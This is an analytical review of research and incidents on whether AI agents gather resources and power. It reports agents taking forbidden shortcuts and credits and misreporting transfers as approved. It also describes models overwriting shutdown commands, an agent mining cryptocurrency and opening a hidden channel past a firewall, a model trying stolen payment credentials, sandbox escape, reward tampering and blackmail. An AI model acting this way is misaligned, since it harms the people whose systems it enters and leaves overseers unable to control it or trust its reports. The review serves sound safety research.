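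Air and colleagues reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have given replication less weight. Live in the Future objects that Anthropic dropped replication from its safety thresholds only three months before Palisade published its hacking test. The objection is somewhat overstated, since Anthropic's models did not copy themselves in that test. If replication is a poor guide to power, a company has a good reason to stop using it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but only if the company replaces it with a better measure.

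### Tests as early warnings

Someone who designs tests of whether an AI system can copy itself can accept that a system could pass them without having power, and still defend them as early warnings. A system that acted against its developer's wishes for long would need computing that the developer could not switch off. Renting or stealing a server is easy compared with defeating a government, and many people could do it. If a system cannot do that, there is little reason to fear that it could take over a country from outside. Researchers can test for this ability cheaply and long before anyone gets hurt.

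This is a good reason to pay attention when a system fails a test. How much we learn from a pass depends on how many harmless systems would also pass. Suppose 5 out of 100 systems could do great damage if they escaped, and all 5 pass a copying test.

| Harmless systems that pass | All systems that pass | Share of these that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 95 | 15 | 33% |
| 60 of 95 | 65 | 8% |

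In both cases, a system that fails is safe in this respect. But when most harmless systems also pass, a pass raises the chance that a system is dangerous only from 5 to 8 per cent. As models improve, more of them can copy themselves to an undefended machine, so the same test becomes less useful as a warning.

The defence also assumes that a dangerous system would have to obtain its own computing resources. That is true of a system that escapes and has to support itself, but not of one that does its damage through access its developer has given it or by persuading people to act for it. If one of the 5 dangerous systems were of the second kind and could not copy itself, it would fail the test and people would wrongly feel safer.

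A more direct test of power would measure whether an agent can bring about outcomes that people are trying to prevent. Researchers could ask an agent to get a committee of volunteers to choose one of two proposals, while a human team tried to get the committee to choose the other. They would repeat this with many committees, randomly giving the agent nothing, $1,000 or $10,000 in each trial. If the agent won 20 per cent of the trials without money and 22 per cent with $10,000, the money would have added almost nothing to its power over that decision. If it won 70 per cent with $10,000, counting its money would be a reasonable way to judge how dangerous it was, at least in contests of that kind.

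The researchers could also change the opposition. Telling the human team halfway through that its opponent was an AI with a large budget would show how much of the agent's success depended on nobody noticing. Freezing the agent's account then would show whether the agent could recover from losing the money, or had already used it to win over enough of the committee.

Such experiments would still overestimate some kinds of power and underestimate others. People will not defend a committee vote as hard as they would defend their government, so an agent that wins the vote might lose a more serious contest. But an agent in an experiment has only a few days to win people's trust, while one in a company may have years.

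Dependence must be measured differently, because no contest takes place. A company could switch off its agents for a day without warning and record which work stopped, what people managed to do themselves, and how soon someone insisted on switching them back on.

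## Whether AI systems gather resources without being told to

In the copying and business tests, people told the agents what to get. If the arguments about AI are right, systems will also gather resources that nobody asked for. The evidence on this comes from propensity tests, which measure what a system tends to do without being asked, and from incidents in which a system surprised the people running it.

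Researchers who run a propensity test know how many chances they gave the system to misbehave, so they can report a rate. Incidents happen in real settings, but it is usually hard to tell how many runs passed without one.

### What researchers score as power-seeking

Many experiments on power-seeking do not involve resources. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, experimenters often measure power-seeking as a model's tendency to escape human control or to win by illegitimate means. In one experiment, models playing chess against a strong program sometimes altered the board in their favour, especially when told they could not win by normal play. In another, models solving maths problems were asked to shut themselves down, and some overwrote the shutdown command.

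A model that blocks its own shutdown gains no money or computing resources. But it prevents an outcome that someone else wants, so it exercises power, at least over whether it keeps running. A chess player gains pieces, but they are worth nothing once the game is over.

Other tests combine resources and power into a single score. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing information in a model's weights, has a second model rate answers from 1 to 4 for power-seeking. The scoring instructions list resources alongside power, influence, authority and control. A model that said it wanted a bigger budget could therefore get the same score as one that said it wanted to run a country. In either case, the model would only be stating a wish and would gain nothing by answering.

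### One model at sixteen points in its training

InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark, uses 76 written tasks to test whether a model's answers contain reasoning about evading shutdown, hacking computers, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned or deceiving people. Hacking and copying could bring a system resources, but the model only has to write about them in these tasks. A high score is evidence of what a model is inclined to write, but does not show that the model gained anything.

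Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the benchmark to follow a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through the later stages of its training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers. Finally, it went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check, as in mathematics and coding.

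| Point in training | Tasks with instrumental reasoning, out of 76 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 19 | 25% |
| After learning from comparisons | 29 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1375 | 13 | 17% |
| Final version | 9 | 12% |

The rate peaked early and ended at less than half of where it began. In a larger version of the model, it also dropped overall, starting at 36 per cent and ending at 22. If rewarding a model for success generally taught it to reason about survival and control, the rate should have kept rising.

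The peak is less certain than the decline. The two models that judged the answers agreed on only 55 per cent of them at step 200, little better than chance, but on 88 per cent for the final version. The limit on answer length may also explain part of the decline. The researchers cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens, and this kind of training often makes models write longer reasoning, so later versions may have run out of space before writing anything the judges would have flagged.

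Even if the fall is real, it comes from training on problems, such as algebra, that give a model little reason to acquire resources. Training on tasks where money or computing power helps could have a different effect.

### Shortcuts at work

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) observed what agents did rather than what they wrote. They gave each agent a task in a simulated workplace with files, tools and rules. Every task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a cloud service was about to slow down because its budget had run short. The agent could scale the service back and ask for more money, or it could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent could submit a computing job from an account with higher priority than the one assigned to it. Some other tasks let the agent tamper with controls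 that were about to shut down the machine it was using.

The first two shortcuts would give the agent resources. Tampering with the shutdown controls would give it some power over what happened to the machine, much as in the experiment with the maths problems.

Ten models each did all seven jobs three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of these. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it, though with 168 runs each, their true rates could still be as high as about 2 per cent.

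The conditions differed in what the agent knew and what it could gain.

| Condition | Runs in which agents took the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| The same, but someone is monitoring the agent | 6 |
| The same, but the rules are vague | 14 |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical, with talk of existential stakes | 3 |
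| Shortcut permitted and useful for the job | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless for the job | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

Agents took the shortcut most often when they could not finish the job without it. They almost never took it when it was allowed but did not help, even though they could have gained spare credits. This is some evidence against the idea that these models gather resources for their own sake.

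This is not decisive, because several of the seven shortcuts yielded nothing an agent could save. The agents also had no obvious reason to save, since each run ended when the job did.

The amount an agent takes is as informative as how often it takes. In one run, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 made all the savings it safely could and was still 500 credits short. It then took 500 credits from another team and noted that the finance department would sort out the transfer afterwards. When GPT-5.5 faced the same blocked procedure, it reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. GLM-5.1 gained resources, but the credits went to its team and would be spent on keeping the service running, so the transfer does not seem to have let the model do anything it could not do before.

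The agents usually had a chance to learn that they were breaking the rules. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 cases and found that in 83 the agent had taken a shortcut aimed at completing the job. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened a document that stated the relevant limits. Some agents then misreported what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, described an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved". The false report could matter more than the credits themselves, because an employer who believes a transfer was approved has no reason to reverse it.

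Tests that put more pressure on models have produced higher rates. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, models under pressure often chose dangerous tools in simulations run for the 2025 benchmark PropensityBench. They also describe a 2026 study by Mia Hopman and colleagues in which models rarely schemed in realistic scenarios about acquiring resources, but the results were very sensitive to short passages in the prompt that encouraged the models to act as independent agents. So a figure for how often AI systems seek resources would mean little without a description of the model, the prompt and the opportunity.

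### Agents with nothing to do

An agent that breaks a rule to finish a job may be doing so only for the job, and giving it no job removes that explanation. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told six models that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and at the end of every cycle it left itself a note for the next one. It could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly when asked.

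In 7 of the 18 runs, the agent invented a project and worked through it. One agent running OpenAI's o3 designed an algorithm based on ant trails and wrote a program to test it, although it could not run the program. In another 4 runs, the agents carried out experiments on themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted what it would do first in the next cycle, and got it wrong. In the other 7, the agents philosophised about their own nature. All the GPT-5 and o3 runs were spent on projects, and all the Claude Opus 4.1 runs on philosophy.

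The agents did not hoard resources, but they had little opportunity to. They had no money or servers and no means of getting either. They could have asked the operator for some, but a request alone would not count as acquiring resources. They could accumulate only memories. Claude Opus 4.1 finished with about 32 stored entries on average and Grok 4 with about 6, but the number of entries is not a sensible measure of power-seeking.

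The idle agents in Szeider's study had nothing to gather, so the fact that they gathered nothing says little about whether they would. Testing this would require giving idle agents a small budget and some way to increase it, then observing whether they did so and how they used the proceeds. The models in the study are also more than a year old, and newer ones might behave differently when left idle.

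### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report, describes how a team using Alibaba's cloud trained a software-writing agent called ROME. One morning, the cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital coins by doing large numbers of calculations. The team at first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. But the violations kept recurring, and their times matched episodes of reinforcement learning in which the agent was using tools and running code.

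The logs showed that the agent itself had started the steps that led to the traffic. It had diverted graphics chips from its own training to mining. In another instance, it opened a hidden connection from a cloud machine to an outside address, which could let someone bypass the firewall. Nobody had asked for either action, and the tasks did not require them.

The team had already given the agent the chips to use, so its gain would be any coins it earned by using them without authorisation. Whether this gave the agent power depends on whether it could ever have spent the coins. The team's description of the incident mentions no wallet, amount or attempt to buy anything. The agent may well have copied a mining program that already contained a stranger's wallet, in which case the coins would have been of no use to it.

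The hidden connection has no value as property, but it is more worrying than the coins where power is concerned. The team notes that such a channel can weaken supervision of the agent. A count of the agent's resources would include the coins but not the connection.

### Money for a phone number

In another incident, a model looked for money with a clear purpose. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

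In one of these cases, Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address to carry out its plan, and registering one required a phone number. To pay for a number, it tried to use other people's payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email provider and no longer needed the money.

A system that wanted money for general use would have had a reason to keep looking. Anthropic found no evidence in any of the four cases that a model had goals beyond the exercise. That is only moderately reassuring, because Mythos 5 later got into a real company's database. It gained real but temporary power over someone else's data without having any money.

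This is one of the few investigations for which the number of uneventful runs is roughly known. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as the four. Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleading rate, because most of those runs gave the model no way to reach the internet. An initial search for signs of internet access reduced the total to 9.2 million, some of which may have contained only a web address.

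### Working around restrictions

Smaller incidents are more common and often easier to interpret. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) groups some of them into four categories. The incidents include actions on American government websites, and Anthropic considers their impact minimal.

| What Claude did | Gain in resources | Gain in power |
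|---|---|---|
| Used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | Use of someone else's computer | Some, until the owner repairs the flaw |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | None | None |
| Got round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee | Data | Little beyond what the data lets it do |
| Used link-shortening services to get round limits on its tool for reading web pages | None, apart from the pages | A little, since the limits no longer bind it |

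AI systems can take unauthorised actions that gain them no resources. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote to a police department about a homicide, claiming to remember seeing someone who matched the description. If officers had acted on this, they might have wasted days or questioned an innocent person, but the model would have gained nothing.

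In the cases of the data and the shortened links, as in the workplace tests, a restriction blocked the model from something it was trying to reach, and the model got around it. The term "resource acquisition" is accurate for the data, but it suggests stockpiling, and reading one page the model should have paid for is closer to bypassing a barrier for an immediate purpose.

### Four explanations

Several explanations fit these cases. The system may be gathering resources for later use, as predicted in the classic arguments, or it may be trying to finish its task and taking whatever is in the way. It may also have learned in training that certain actions bring rewards, or be imitating something in its training text.

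The systems' attempts to finish their tasks explain most of the evidence well, including GLM-5.1's 500 credits and Mythos 5's search for a phone number. They do not explain the mining, which contributed nothing to ROME's tasks.

The idea that the agent was saving for later does not explain the mining very well either. An agent in reinforcement learning normally starts each episode afresh, so a coin earned in one episode would be useful in the next only if the agent could find the wallet again. Reward could explain the mining indirectly, because rewarding a success may also strengthen pointless actions the agent happened to take on the way to it. Imitation could also explain it, because ROME's training data drew on about a million public code repositories, and mining programs are common in public code. The published description does not include enough information to tell which explanation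 is right.

A model that Anthropic trained to misbehave provides better evidence about reward. *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that researchers put a large Claude model through reinforcement learning on many tasks that rewarded cheating. In later simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole login details and attacked other systems to steal an answer key. It would also tamper with the process that determined its rewards.

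An answer key is a narrow resource, useful for little besides raising a test score, while stolen login details are much more general. A system that optimized only for its score could therefore gain considerable power by stealing login details to raise it, and could harm the people whose systems it attacked even if it was not trying to take their money.

The evidence for imitation comes mainly from experiments in which a Claude model, working at a fictional company, tried to blackmail people. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic traced this behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. It also said it had eliminated the behaviour in newer models. Blackmail is an attempt to gain power over a person, so this suggests that a system can seek power by imitating AI systems in stories,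 without having worked out that power would be useful.

However, imitation seems a poor explanation of the workplace results. Blocking the official procedure made the agents more likely to take the shortcut, but talk of existential stakes did not, even though stories about rogue machines tend to involve high stakes.

### Telling the explanations apart

The four explanations make different predictions about what a system will do once it has enough.

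| Explanation | Does the system take more than the job needs? | What should change its behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Saving for later use | Yes, if it expects to have a use for the surplus | Learning that there will be no later jobs |
| Finishing the job | No, apart from a margin for error | An authorised way to finish |
| Reward learned in training | Yes, if larger holdings went with reward | Different rewards in training |
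| Imitation of text | Only if the text it imitates does | A setting that no longer resembles the text |

Suppose an agent needs 500 credits for a job, and another team has 10,000 unused. If the agent takes 500, it is probably just finishing the job, but if it takes all 10,000, it is doing more than that. Taking 600 is ambiguous, because a sensible agent that was unsure how many it needed would take some extra.

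Researchers could resolve this by varying what the agent knows. They could tell some agents that the price is fixed at 500, which removes the need for a margin, and others that a second job will follow next week at an unknown cost. An agent that took 500 in the first case and 3,000 in the second would be saving for later. One that took 3,000 in both cases would look more like it was acting out of habit. To find out whether the habit came from reward or from imitation, researchers would have to compare versions of the model trained with different rewards or on different text, as Alparslan and colleagues compared versions from different stages of training.

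Cancelling the job after the agent has taken the credits would also help. An agent that wanted them only for the job has no further use for them, and might return them if that were easy. But keeping them would be weak evidence of hoarding, since an agent may not think of giving them back. Spending effort to hide them would be much stronger evidence.

A system that was saving resources for later might pass all these tests if it recognised them as tests. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of such awareness in only 11 of their 1,680 runs, but suspicion need not appear in a model's written output. A cautious system would also have little reason to risk revealing that it hoards resources for a few thousand imaginary credits.

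The difference between finishing a job and saving for later also shrinks as jobs get longer. An agent that has to submit one report needs a fixed amount of computing and has no use for more. An agent that has to keep a hospital's computers running indefinitely could always use another reserve in case of a power cut, a price rise or an attack. If it built up reserves without limit, it would still be doing its job, but it would behave much like the systems Omohundro and Bostrom described. Nearly all the agents in these tests and incidents had jobs that ended within hours or days, which may explain their restraint as much as anything about the agents themselves does.
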